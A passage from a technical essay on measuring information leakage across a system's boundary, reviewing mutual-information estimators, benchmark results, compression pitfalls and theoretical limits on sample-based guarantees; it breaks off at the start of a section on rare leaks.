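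For infiltration, both scores also take V, A and P as inputs. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues applied their version of this method to ten minutes of breathing and heart-rate data from a sleeping patient. The estimated flow from breathing to heart rate was two to three times the reverse flow at most time lags, as earlier studies had found. A package based on conditional-independence tests gave values orders of magnitude smaller on the same data. The true flow is unknown, so the comparison cannot show which magnitude is right.

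### A benchmark without a winner

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested nearest-neighbour, critic-based and diffusion estimators on data with known mutual information. The team includes two of MINDE's three inventors, which makes its findings against MINDE more credible.

Some of the tests start with two variables that have a known dependence, then distort each one separately with an invertible map, which changes the data but not the mutual information. Others pair real images so that they share a known amount of information. For example, two randomly chosen pictures of the same handwritten digit share only the digit's identity, which carries at most ln 10 (about 2.3) nats.

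One series of tests increased the number of variables while keeping the mutual information at 2 nats per pair. The table below gives the mean estimates, in nats, over ten runs with 100,000 training samples. The last column is for the same Gaussian data after a transformation that makes each coordinate uniform.

| Pairs of variables | True value | InfoNCE | MINE | KSG | MINDE-C | MINDE-C, uniform coordinates |
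|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.95 | 6.66 | 7.38 | 7.81 | 7.25 |
| 16 | 32 | 6.24 | 9.81 | 8.14 | 31.00 | 22.61 |
| 64 | 128 | 6.24 | 9.51 | 4.95 | 99.58 | 50.08 |

InfoNCE levels off at ln 512, or about 6.2 nats. KSG is the most accurate for one pair, but its estimate eventually falls as the true value rises. On Gaussian data, only the diffusion estimator keeps tracking the true value when it is large, recovering about 100 of 128 nats.

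With uniform coordinates it recovers only about 50. The dependence is identical, so the shape of the individual variables accounts for the whole drop. The score of a Gaussian is a straight line, which is easy for a network to learn. A uniform density falls to zero at its edges, and after a little noise is added, its score becomes very steep there. In this case an investigator could first transform each coordinate back to a Gaussian, but real data rarely allow such a simple fix. The network had only about 11,000 weights, and a larger one might have done better.

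Diffusion estimators also need the most data. For four Gaussian pairs with a true value of 8 nats, MINDE-C gave 360 nats from 100 samples, 29 from 1,000 and 8.1 from 10,000. KSG gave 3.4, 5.2 and 6.6. With too short a recording, KSG would underestimate the leak and MINDE would greatly overestimate it. Errors can remain at 10,000 samples even when the variables are independent and the true value is zero. On one such skewed distribution, MINDE-C was wrong by 1.77 nats on average, while KSG and the critics had errors of 0.00.

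On raw images of digits, the ranking of the estimators depended on the task. When the images shared only the digit's identity (2.3 nats), MINE was off by 0.40 nats and MINDE-C by 0.51. When they shared a continuous brightness level (5 nats), MINE was off by 2.30 nats and MINDE-C by 0.93. The nearest-neighbour methods did not finish in the time allowed, but one of them, KSG, had errors of at most 0.01 nats on 16 features extracted from colour photographs. With 512 features, MINDE failed numerically, while the critic-based estimators stayed within 0.05 nats.

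Foresti and colleagues explain that a generative estimator has to learn everything about the variable it models, including whatever is unrelated to the other variable. For a boundary, this means modelling every regularity of the next viscera to find the few that depend on the environment. MINDE-C only has to model one of the two sides, and Foresti and colleagues recommend conditioning on the larger one. The environment is usually larger than the system, so it makes sense to add noise to (V′, A′) and condition on E. The benchmark tested the estimators only on ordinary mutual information, so it gives no direct evidence of how well they work when (V, A, P) is large.

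They conclude that there is "no universal winner". Nearest-neighbour methods are best with few variables and little data, critics do well on compact features that carry little information, and diffusion does best when there is a lot of information spread over many variables. An investigator therefore needs a rough idea of how much information there is and how it is spread before choosing a method.

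### Precision, rare events and the noise floor

In low dimensions, every estimator in the benchmark underestimated mutual information as the true value approached 10 nats, even on Gaussian data. Foresti and colleagues identify three obstacles besides the number of samples.

Numerical precision can limit even a correct formula. The mutual information I of a Gaussian pair with correlation ρ is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), and as ρ approaches one, this formula multiplies a small error in ρ by roughly e^(2I). At ρ = 0.999999, I is 6.56 nats. Rounding ρ down by a millionth gives 6.21, and rounding it up by a millionth gives infinity. Foresti and colleagues take a millionth as roughly the accuracy of single-precision arithmetic, and note that their estimates level off near 6.56 nats.

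This limit depends on the method of calculation. At the same ρ, X − Y has a standard deviation of 0.0014, which single precision resolves easily, so estimating directly from X − Y avoids the problem for Gaussian data. A general-purpose estimator cannot rely on this method. The limit also applies to each pair separately, so 128 nats spread over 64 pairs do not cause the problem.

Rare events make some flows hard to estimate by any method. Mutual information is the average of ln r, where r is the density ratio from the critic-based bounds, and in some systems ln r varies greatly between steps. Suppose the environment is silent at 999 steps in 1,000, and at the other it emits the results of 1,000 fair coin flips, which the viscera copy. The flow is 0.70 nats per step, but ln r is 0.001 at a silent step and 700 at an active one, with a standard deviation of 22. Even if r were known exactly, averaging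 ln r over 1,000 independent steps would give a standard error as large as the flow. More than a third of recordings of that length would contain no active step.

Foresti and colleagues built such a test. In practice the variance appeared mostly as bias, because the estimators failed to learn the rare part of the distribution. At a true mutual information of 10 nats, MINDE-C was off by 4.3 nats, InfoNCE by 6.3, KSG by 6.4 and MINE by 6.8. On Gaussian data with the same true mutual information and number of samples, the same estimators were off by between 2.3 and 3.9 nats.

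The noise floor affects only diffusion. The integral should start at t = 0, but the score can become infinitely steep there, so in practice it starts at some small noise level t₀. The estimator then measures the information between Y and a slightly blurred X, which by the data processing inequality cannot exceed the true value. In the Gaussian case, the integral from t₀ gives

½ ln [ (1 + t₀) / (1 − ρ² + t₀) ]

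Foresti and colleagues give an example with correlation ρ = 1 − 10⁻⁹, where the true mutual information is 10.0 nats. Adding noise with a variance of 10⁻⁵ to X alone reduces it to 5.8 nats, because the noise is larger than the typical difference between the two variables and erases the finest digits they share.

Lowering t₀ recovers the lost information but requires more data. Foresti and colleagues prove an error bound for MINDE-C under which the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the dimension of X, and more slowly than the mutual information, but the bound assumes that the scores have a fixed maximum steepness. For a Gaussian pair, the steepness near t₀ is about 1/(e^(−2I) + t₀), which grows exponentially with the pair's mutual information I until it levels off near 1/t₀. The bound therefore applies to a flow made up of many weak links. When a few variables carry a large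 flow, as when the viscera hold a precise copy of one external quantity, a diffusion estimator must either use a larger t₀ and lose information or learn a score too steep for the available data.

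## Compressing the variables before measuring

Two pictures of the same handwritten digit can have 784 pixels each and share only the digit they show. If an investigator replaces each picture with a guess at its digit, only ten values remain on each side, and simple counting works again. Similarly, the viscera and the environment may have thousands of variables while any leak between them depends on only a few combinations of those variables. Compression often helps in practice. Foresti and colleagues found that estimators that failed on raw images did well on compressed ones.

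By the data processing inequality, summarising (V′, A′) and E cannot raise the measured flow. A guaranteed lower bound on the compressed flow is therefore also a lower bound on the infiltration, and it can show a breach. An upper bound on the compressed flow is not enough to show that the boundary is intact, because the summary may have discarded the information that leaks. Suppose an investigator keeps only the ten directions in which the environment varies most, but the viscera exactly copy a faint chemical signal that hardly varies by comparison. The compressed flow is then close to zero despite the leak.

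Choosing both summaries together, so that they keep what the two sides share, reduces this risk. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* compares the two approaches on a pair of 500-dimensional variables that share 4 bits. With 16,384 samples, compressing each variable on its own gave an estimate of 1.6 bits, while compressing them jointly gave 3.7. The estimate has a guarantee only if the summaries, like a critic, are chosen using separate data from that used to measure the flow.

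### Compressing the condition

These conclusions require the full V, A and P, but counting and nearest-neighbour methods fail on these variables in a large system. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* specifies that its variables are "not compressed representations" and leaves compressed versions to a possible later post. Anyone who conditions on a summary of (V, A, P) therefore measures something other than infiltration, and the result may be too high or too low.

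The earlier camera and encryption examples show both errors. If the viscera store the reading of a sensor cell P₁ that copies a fair coin in the environment, the boundary is sealed, but a summary that drops P₁ gives a false leak of one bit. If the viscera instead use a fair coin V₁ of their own to encrypt the outside coin, the infiltration is one bit, but a summary that drops V₁ gives an estimate of zero.

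The two errors can also cancel. If the viscera store P₁ and use V₁ to encrypt a second coin in the environment, the true infiltration is one bit. After the investigator drops P₁ and V₁, the measured flow is still one bit, but it is about the wrong coin.

A short calculation covers all these cases. Write X for (V′, A′), Y for E, Z for (V, A, P) and C for a summary computed from Z. Expanding I(X;(Y,Z)|C) with the chain rule in both orders gives

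I(X;Y|C) − I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Z|C) − I(X;Z|C,Y)

The left-hand side is the error due to compression. The right-hand side is the information the discarded detail of Z gives about X, minus the information it gives when Y is also known. This difference is 1 − 0 bits for the sensor cell P₁ and 0 − 1 bits for the key V₁. With discrete variables, neither term can exceed H(Z|C), the entropy of the discarded detail, so the magnitude of the error cannot exceed it either. In a large system, however, that entropy may be hundreds of bits.

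The formula also rules out false leaks when C predicts X as well as the whole of Z does, because I(X;Z|C) is then zero and the compressed flow cannot exceed the infiltration. But to confirm that C meets this condition, the investigator must show that a conditional mutual information involving all of Z is zero, which is the same kind of claim needed to show that a boundary is intact.

Even a very accurate summary can create a large false leak. Let P be an exact copy of a Gaussian E with variance one, and let V′ be P plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The infiltration is zero. Suppose the summary reproduces P with an independent Gaussian error of variance 0.01, so that it accounts for about 99% of P's variance. The remaining uncertainty about E is about as large as the noise in V′, and the measured flow is 0.34 nats. Reducing the standard deviation of the noise in V′ to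 0.01 raises the measured flow to 2.30 nats. A system that reads its own sensors more precisely therefore needs a more accurate summary.

This problem also arises in tests of conditional independence. *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2024) shows that existing tests can give wrong results when applied to discretised readings as if they were the original continuous variables. It corrects for this by estimating covariances that involve the original variables. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, improve on such corrections by not reducing each reading to a binary value. Both methods need at least a coarse reading of each variable, so they cannot help if the summary has dropped one.

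### A protocol for dependence in few dimensions

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* develops a full procedure for estimating ordinary mutual information when the dependence has few dimensions. Its critic consists of two neural networks, one that reduces x to k numbers and one that reduces y to k numbers, and its score is the dot product of their outputs. Both reductions are therefore learned together when the critic is trained.

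The investigator tracks the estimate on held-out data during training and stops where it peaks, then uses the estimate on the training data at that point because the held-out estimate tends to be too low. The investigator then raises k from 1 until the estimate stops rising. To correct for limited data, the investigator splits the recording into γ equal parts and averages their estimates, repeating this for each γ from 1 to 10. A straight line fitted to these averages and extended to γ = 0 gives the estimate for unlimited data.

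The protocol can also end without a reliable estimate. The investigator fits a₀ + a₁γ + a₂γ² to the results and, if |a₂/a₁| exceeds 0.1, drops the largest γ and fits again. If the range shrinks to γ ≤ 5, the investigator treats the estimate as unreliable. The investigator also checks for points that lie consistently on one side of the final line.

In the 500-dimensional test, ten hidden pairs of Gaussian variables carry the 4 bits, and fixed random neural networks turn each side into 500 numbers. From 256 samples, the protocol gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits, depending on its settings and the sample size, and the diffusion estimator MINDE-C gave 131 bits even with 16,384 samples. For larger flows, up to about 10 bits, the protocol adds noise to the summaries and penalises unnecessary detail in them, which limits overfitting. With this change, a few hundred samples of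 500-dimensional data were also enough to measure 8 bits.

However, with 16,384 samples the protocol estimated 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, so more data produced a narrower interval that missed the true value. The final estimate is also not a lower bound, because it relies on training data and an extrapolation. The paper reports that its estimates never significantly exceeded the true value in its experiments, but this does not guarantee that they never will. To show a breach, an investigator would need a lower bound computed on held-out data.

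To show why the dependence must have few dimensions, *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* keeps the total at 4 bits and spreads it over more hidden pairs. For K Gaussian pairs, each with correlation ρ, it derives a rough minimum number of samples for detecting any dependence at all:

N > K(1 − ρ)² / (2ρ²)

| Hidden pairs K | Correlation of each pair | Samples needed for detection | Result with up to about 100,000 samples |
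|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 1 or 2 | Close to 4 bits |
| 100 | 0.23 | 550 | Only part of the 4 bits |
| 500 | 0.11 | 18,000 | Far below 4 bits |

When a fixed amount of information is spread over more pairs, ρ² falls in proportion to 1/K, so the minimum amount of data grows roughly as K². This calculation ignores interactions between pairs and the data needed to learn the networks' transformations, and accurate measurement takes more data than detection. The protocol therefore suits a strong leak through a few channels, whereas the error bound for diffusion estimators is more favourable when the flow consists of many weak links.

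### Averages over random projections

*Sliced Mutual Information* (Goldfeld and Greenewald, 2021) uses random projections instead of a learned summary. Each variable is projected onto its own random direction, which reduces X and Y to one number each. Sliced mutual information is the mutual information between these two numbers, averaged over all pairs of directions. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, and it never exceeds I(X;Y). If the mutual information between projections is bounded and the estimator for single numbers works well, the error with n samples and m pairs of directions shrinks roughly as 1/√n + 1/√m, however many dimensions X and Y have.

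Goldfeld and Greenewald warn against treating sliced mutual information as a proxy for ordinary mutual information. *Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the two can differ. In the Gaussian test case with d pairs of correlation ρ, projections onto directions θ and φ have correlation ρ(θ·φ). Two random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and (θ·φ)² averages 1/d, so most pairs of projections are almost independent. For large d, the sliced value is close to ρ²/(2d). With d = 20 and ρ = 0.9, the ordinary mutual information is 16.6 nats and the sliced value is 0.022. As ρ approaches one, the ordinary value grows without limit, but the sliced value never exceeds 0.027. The small estimation error is therefore less impressive than it seems, because an error of 0.01 nats would be almost half the sliced value.

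Sliced mutual information can also rise when the true value falls. If all 20 coordinates on each side repeat a single pair with correlation 0.9, the true value falls from 16.6 to 0.83 nats, while the sliced value rises from 0.022 to 0.83. Semenenko and colleagues found the same reversal with a five-dimensional signal sent through a noisy channel. When they rescaled the signal one way, the channel transmitted 7.5 nats and the sliced value was below 0.2. Under another rescaling, the channel transmitted only 3.0 nats, but the sliced value was 1.8. At a boundary, a rise in the sliced value might mean only that the system had begun to store the same information in more places.

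In *InfoAtlas*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use slicing to extend a pretrained estimator beyond 20 dimensions, but they acknowledge similar problems. Suppose x and y each have two dimensions. If one pair of coordinates is perfectly correlated and the other is unrelated, the sliced mutual information is the same as if both pairs had correlation 0.796. The full mutual information is infinite in the first case and about 1.0 nats in the second. In another example, x and y lie at the same distance from the origin but in independent random directions. Either vector determines the distance exactly, but a single projection depends on both the distance and a random angle. Hu and colleagues note that averaging over more projections reduces the scatter but not the bias. Projecting onto several dimensions at once preserves more of the dependence.

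An investigator can also search for the most informative projections instead of averaging. For Gaussian variables, the best k directions on each side capture only the k strongest correlations. If 500 equally weak, independent links carry the flow, the best single direction on each side captures 1/500 of it.

Some loss of this kind may be hard to avoid in any measure that is easier to estimate. Ordinary mutual information obeys the data processing inequality, but no estimator of it based on a fixed number of samples is right on average for every distribution. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) shows that requiring a measure to obey the inequality and also have such an estimator severely restricts the choice. The squared determinant of the table of joint probabilities meets both requirements, but it is zero for some dependent variables, so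 it would miss some leaks.

Slicing has a more basic problem for infiltration, because the conditional version that Goldfeld and Greenewald define conditions on one random projection of Z, which reduces (V, A, P) to a single number. If P is an exact copy of an environment with several coordinates, and the viscera copy P, the boundary is sealed, but the conditional sliced value is still positive because one projection of P does not determine E. Slicing only (V′, A′) and E would preserve the lower bound, but the conditioning variable would have as many dimensions as before.

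### Checking the condition with the same data

Raising k does not reliably show whether the dependence is low-dimensional, as the protocol requires, because the estimate also stays level when the dependence is spread too thinly to detect. In the 500-dimensional test, the estimate levelled off at k = 32, which suggests that 32 numbers on each side are enough to capture the dependence. But below the minimum sample size, the estimates were near zero for every k.

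A flow can have a detectable part and an undetectable one. Suppose ten strong pairs carry 4 bits, another 500 weak pairs carry 4 more, and the recording has 1,000 samples. The strong pairs are easy to find, but the weak ones need about 18,000 samples. As k grows, the estimate would probably level off near 4 bits, half the true flow. Splitting the recording would not reveal the error, because it only compares sample sizes between 100 and 1,000. (A leak through the parity of many cells would be harder still to find.)

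The checks can give the wrong result in small systems too. On a benchmark with three variables on each side and a spiral distortion, the protocol with a small network gave 0.69 ± 0.04 nats and passed the curvature check, although the true value was 1.02. A larger network gave 0.99 ± 0.05. With five variables on each side and the same true value, the larger network gave an accurate estimate of 1.04 ± 0.08 but failed the check. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* notes that an estimate may be unreliable even when the points lie on a straight line, for instance if the critic is too restricted.

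Compressing the variables with a network pretrained on data from outside the recording can help estimates settle with fewer samples. In tests on colour photographs from ten classes, the protocol used a network pretrained on far more data, and its estimates soon settled at about 3 bits. Estimates from networks trained from scratch were still rising near 100,000 samples. The paper treats the 3 bits as an empirical upper bound. By the data processing inequality, however, the images may share more information than any fixed compression retains, so the 3 bits limit only what that network can pass on.

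If V, A and P are left uncompressed, a guaranteed lower bound above the tolerance ε shows a breach even when the dependence has many dimensions. A small estimate from compressed variables justifies calling the boundary intact only if there is a separate reason to believe that the summaries preserve every possible leak. That reason might come from the physics of the system, but not from a low estimate based on the same summaries.

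## Why a large flow cannot be guaranteed from samples alone

A guaranteed lower bound can show that a boundary leaks, but it may fall far short of the true flow. McAllester and Stratos proved that when the flow is large, this shortfall is unavoidable for any method of computing the bound.

Let B be any rule that turns N independent samples of (X, Y) into a number. Suppose that, whatever the distribution of X and Y, B is no greater than their mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96,

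B ≤ 2 ln N + 5

The true mutual information does not appear on the right-hand side.

| Samples N | Ceiling in nats | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.8 | 27 |
| 1 million | 32.6 | 47 |
| 1 billion | 46.4 | 67 |
| 1 trillion | 60.3 | 87 |

If a system's viscera copy 1,000 independent fair coin flips at every step, the flow is 693 nats, but any lower bound guaranteed from a million samples will be less than 5% of that. Guaranteeing the full 693 nats would take about 10¹⁴⁹ samples.

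### A smaller world that produces the same data

For discrete variables, mutual information never exceeds the entropy of X. A guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is therefore also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy, so it is enough to show that no such bound on entropy can be large.

McAllester and Stratos start from a distribution with very many states and build a second one with far fewer. They sort the states from most to least probable and leave the first kN² unchanged, where k is a number they choose later. They replace the remaining states, the tail, with kN² equally likely states that have the same total probability as the tail. The new distribution has at most 2kN² states, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).

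Samples from the two distributions are hard to tell apart. In the original, at least kN² states are at least as probable as any given tail state, so a tail state's own probability is at most 1/(kN²). The same limit holds in the new distribution. Two samples therefore land on the same tail state with probability at most 1/(kN²). Since N samples form about N²/2 pairs, the expected number of matches is at most 1/(2k), or 0.015 with k = 34. Tail states therefore almost never repeat under either distribution, and when they don't, the pattern of repeats doesn't indicate which distribution produced the samples.

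When the data come from the smaller world, a valid bound must stay below ln(2kN²) with probability 0.99. Because the larger world produces the same pattern of repeats, the bound must stay below that value there too, though the chance of exceeding it can be higher by about 1/k, or 0.03. With k = 34, the value is 2 ln N + 4.2, which the theorem rounds up.

This argument does not fully prove the theorem, because it covers bounds that depend only on how often states repeat, while the theorem covers any function of the samples. Someone who also looked at the states themselves might notice some that do not exist in the smaller world.

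Choosing the smaller world at random closes the gap. Draw M pairs (x, y) from the original distribution, and let the new world consist of those M pairs, all equally likely. Its mutual information is at most ln M. To sample from it, one picks N entries from the list with replacement. If no entry comes up twice, the result is simply N independent draws from the original distribution, and no function of the data can reveal the difference. Some entry comes up twice with probability at most N²/2M, so

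P( B > ln M ) ≤ 0.01 + N²/2M

Setting M to 16.7N² makes the right-hand side 0.04 and gives a ceiling of 2 ln N + 2.8, slightly lower than the original. The argument also applies to continuous variables without the binning that McAllester and Stratos use.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call this the sample–resample construction. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, use it to ask when data can show that every model in some class predicts badly. They prove that if a lower bound on the best achievable loss is computed from N samples and is guaranteed to fail with probability at most α, then it exceeds the loss of the best fit to M samples with probability at most α + N²/2M. The entropy ceiling is the special case in which the class contains every distribution and the loss is the log loss. The best achievable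 loss is then the entropy, and the best fit to M samples has a loss of at most ln M.

### Outliers that the sample misses

McAllester and Stratos prove a companion result for the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) when the investigator knows p completely and has N ≥ 2 samples from q. If a lower bound on the divergence is valid with probability at least 1 − δ for every p and q, then the bound is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. For a million samples, ln N is 13.8 nats.

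The proof uses the same fact as their argument about the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which they call the outlier risk lemma: N samples miss an event of probability 1/N at least a quarter of the time. The exact chance is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 0.25 for two samples and rises towards 0.37. Now mix a little of p into q:

q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p

Since q̃ is at least p/N everywhere, ln(p/q̃) is at most ln N, and so is the divergence of p from q̃. With probability at least 1/4, none of the N samples from q̃ come from the added part, and the dataset is then distributed as if drawn from q. The bound can therefore exceed ln N on at most a fraction 4δ of datasets from q, because otherwise it would exceed ln N on more than a fraction δ of datasets from q̃ and break its guarantee.

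The same idea underlies an older result, the Bahadur–Savage theorem, of which Angelopoulos and colleagues include a proof. If a confidence interval for the mean of a variable with no upper or lower limit is valid for every distribution with a finite mean, its expected length is infinite. This is because a huge value with a tiny probability can move the mean arbitrarily far without appearing in the sample. Mutual information is the mean of the log density ratio, which can also be arbitrarily large.

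For mutual information, where p is the joint distribution and q the independent one, the ceiling of ln N applies when p is known but q is only sampled, a setting that McAllester and Stratos admit is awkward. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the theorem for samples from both distributions and concludes that guaranteeing I nats of mutual information takes e^I samples. This does not follow for recorded pairs, because the mixture q̃ is generally not a distribution in which X and Y are independent, so a lower bound on mutual information does not have to allow for it. The entropy argument proves that roughly e^(I/2) samples are required, and a guarantee can exceed ln N, as an example below shows.

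Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, extend the argument to differences of the form D(p‖p₁) − D(p‖p₀). They conclude that a guaranteed interval for the difference is almost always at least

D(p‖p₀) + D(p‖p₁) − 2 ln N

wide. They state this for an investigator who knows p₀ and p₁ exactly and has N samples from p, but in that form it can't be right. If p₀ and p₁ are the same distribution, the difference is zero whatever p is, and the investigator needs no data at all. The conclusion does hold if the investigator knows p₀ and p₁ only through N samples from each. Mixing a little of p into p₀ reduces the first divergence to ln N at most, mixing it into p₁ does the same for the second, and the data may show neither change. The interval must allow for both possibilities. If both divergences are 40 nats, a million samples leave an interval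 at least 52 nats wide.

### The ceiling on infiltration

The same limit applies to infiltration. Suppose an investigator has many recordings of a system, all starting with V, A and P in the same state. Conditioning on a constant changes nothing, so the infiltration at the first step is the ordinary mutual information between (V′, A′) and E. Any guaranteed lower bound on infiltration must hold in this case, where the theorem applies directly.

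When V, A and P vary, the ceiling can be much lower. Build a new world by taking each possible state of (V, A, P) and choosing one outcome for (V′, A′, E) at random, from the outcomes that the original world allows and with their original probabilities. From then on, that state always comes with that outcome. The infiltration in the new world is exactly zero, because once V, A and P are known, nothing else is uncertain. Yet as long as no state of (V, A, P) occurs twice in the recording, the data have the same distribution as before. If (V, A, P) has K equally likely states, then

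P( B > 0 ) ≤ 0.01 + N²/2K

Sixty cells of independent binary noise anywhere in the viscera or boundary make K about 10¹⁸. With a million samples, the second term is less than one in a million, so a valid lower bound is above zero at most about 1% of the time, however much information leaks. An investigator could do as well with no data. Müller and colleagues point out that a rule that returns infinity with probability α and zero otherwise also satisfies the guarantee.

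Continuous variables make this worse, because their exact values never recur. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove that if a test has a false-positive rate of at most α for every conditionally independent distribution with a density, it detects any particular dependence with probability at most α. A guaranteed positive lower bound on infiltration would amount to such a test, so the highest lower bound that can be guaranteed is zero for any number of samples. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) notes that when the conditioning variable is discrete, valid tests can detect any fixed dependence given enough data. With 60 noisy cells, however, a condition first repeats only after about a billion samples.

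A ceiling of zero matters more to someone studying a boundary than the ceiling of 33 nats. A small guaranteed flow is enough to show a breach, but with a ceiling of zero, samples cannot guarantee any flow.

### What each premise is worth

The replacement worlds in these proofs are odd, since they consist of arbitrary lists of states or tie each condition to a single arbitrary outcome. An investigator who can rule out such worlds on other grounds does not need a bound that holds for every distribution, and may be able to guarantee a much larger flow.

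Suppose the investigator knows that X and Y are jointly Gaussian, with one variable on each side. The mutual information is then half the logarithm of the ratio of Y's variance to the variance that remains after predicting Y from X. With 100 samples, standard confidence intervals for the two variances give a 99% lower bound about 0.4 nats below the estimate, whether the true value is 1 nat or 20. The ceiling on a distribution-free lower bound from 100 samples is 14.2 nats.

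Knowing only the number of states makes it possible to bound mutual information from above as well as below. It does not raise the ceiling on the flow that samples can guarantee, because the random smaller world uses only states that the original already had. *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (2024) gives a confidence interval for mutual information when X has k₁ possible values and Y has k₂. An error of at most one bit with 95% confidence takes 3k₁k₂ samples or 30,000, whichever is larger. With 1,000 values on each side, that is 3 million samples for a quantity that cannot exceed about 10 bits (6.9 nats). An earlier method, in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013), first limits how far the observed frequencies can be from the true probabilities. For the same 1,000 values on each side, limiting the total difference to 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 139 million samples.

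Merely detecting a dependence takes fewer samples. *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026) uses a result by Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel that, when each side has k values, distinguishing zero mutual information from at least ε nats takes at least about k/ε samples for small ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

When the conditioning variable is continuous, assuming smoothness can help a test detect dependence. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) studies three real variables and assumes that the distribution of X and Y changes gradually as Z changes. This excludes worlds in which the outcome jumps arbitrarily from one value of Z to the next, so samples with similar values of Z provide evidence about one another. A test that sorts Z into bins can then control false positives and still detect dependence. But the smoothness assumption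 has to come from knowledge of the system, and Z here is a single number rather than the whole of V, A and P.

Accepting lower confidence gains very little. If the bound may fail half the time instead of once in a hundred, the 0.01 in the inequality for B becomes 0.5, but ln M stays the same. Requiring the bound to hold only on average gains more. Song and Ermon (2020), in *Multi-label Contrastive Predictive Coding*, modify InfoNCE so that the critic has to identify all the genuine pairs in a batch at once. With 64 genuine pairs and 63 mismatches for each, the ceiling rises from 4.2 to 8.3 nats, and the expected value still never exceeds the mutual information. But a single estimate can exceed it, as the NWJ estimate, also valid on average, does in the example with 60 copied coins.

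*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) examines another weaker guarantee. For each conditionally independent distribution, the false-positive rate must eventually fall to α or below as the sample grows, but the sample this requires can be arbitrarily large. Even with this weaker guarantee, for any test there is some dependent distribution that it detects with probability barely above α in the long run. Sutherland constructs a test that always detects dependence with probability above α, and almost surely detects it in the long run if the dependence exceeds a chosen threshold. This is close to what an investigator with a tolerance needs, but the investigator can't know whether a given recording is long enough for the guarantee to apply.

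Dropping the assumption that samples are independent can help only if the form of their dependence is known. A bound that is valid for both dependent and independent samples has to hold in more cases than one that is valid only for independent samples, so its ceiling cannot be higher.

The remaining premise is that the investigator has only samples. Extra knowledge does not always remove the ceiling, since the one for D(p‖q) holds even when the investigator knows p completely. But other knowledge does help. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* notes that a valid test with some power is easy to construct if one knows exactly how the average of each variable depends on the condition. An experimenter who chooses the distribution of the inputs gains even more, because they then know the inputs' entropy exactly, and samples alone cannot bound that entropy well from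 below.

### Guarantees and estimates

An estimate can be accurate even when the theorem prevents an investigator from guaranteeing it. McAllester and Stratos's difference-of-entropies estimator gave 104 nats from 384,000 pairs, when the true value was 106. For that many pairs, the theorem caps distribution-free guarantees at 30.7 nats.

The estimate was accurate because the data were Gaussian, but the sample alone could not establish that. The random smaller world for 384,000 pairs has about 2.5 trillion entries and a mutual information of at most 28.5 nats. Data from that world would almost certainly have looked the same, so the estimator would still have given about 104 nats, which would have been about 75 nats too high. Anyone who reports such an estimate for a real boundary is relying on a model of the system as well as the recording.

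Foresti and colleagues blur this distinction in their 2026 benchmark. They correctly cite the theorem as a limit on guaranteed lower bounds, but then claim that if an estimator makes no assumptions about the distribution, its estimate from N samples is "bounded above by log N". Taken literally, this is false. The Miller–Madow correction makes no such assumptions, yet its estimate exceeds ln N when every observation is new. MINDE-C's estimate of about 100 nats in the same benchmark also far exceeds ln N, which is 11.5 for 100,000 samples. One could reply that MINDE-C's neural network makes implicit assumptions that happened to suit the data.

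The example from Foresti and colleagues does not support the claim either. X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y records which of n equal intervals contains X, so the mutual information is ln n. They point out that observing every value of Y takes at least n samples. But an investigator can estimate the number of values without seeing them all, by counting coincidences, which are pairs of samples with the same value. *Neural coding of a natural stimulus ensemble*, which estimates the entropy of nerve signals, gives the example of estimating the length of the year by polling a group of people and counting shared birthdays. Since the n values of Y are equally likely, coincidences begin to appear after about √n samples.

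A guarantee can even exceed ln N. With n = 10¹⁰ the true value is 23.0 nats, and with a million samples ln N is 13.8. Before looking at the data, the investigator chooses to check the rule that Y is the interval containing X. Every recorded pair obeys it, so with 99.5% confidence the probability that a new pair breaks it is at most about five in a million. The million values of Y contain about 50 coincidences, where two samples have the same value. Skórski's *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Rényi Entropy* (2026) bounds how far such a count can stray from its expected value, with explicit constants and for any distribution. This bound implies, again with 99.5% confidence, that two independent draws of Y agree with probability at most 3.1 × 10⁻⁸.

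A mismatched pair therefore obeys the rule with probability at most about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸, while genuine pairs almost always obey it. With a critic that scores only whether a pair obeys the rule, the Donsker–Varadhan bound guarantees about ln(1/(3.3 × 10⁻⁸)), or 17.2 nats. This guarantee holds with 99% confidence and without any assumption about the distribution.

Skórski's results also show that the entropy ceiling is close to the best possible. The collision entropy H₂ is the negative natural log of the probability that two independent draws agree, and it never exceeds the ordinary entropy. Estimating H₂ to a fixed accuracy takes a number of samples proportional to e^(H₂/2). For a uniform distribution the two entropies are equal, so N samples can guarantee an entropy of 2 ln N minus a constant.

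## Why a small flow cannot be guaranteed either

A guaranteed upper bound on the flow would show that a boundary is intact. Samples alone cannot provide one, because a recording may miss the few steps that carry most of the flow.

### A leak too rare to record

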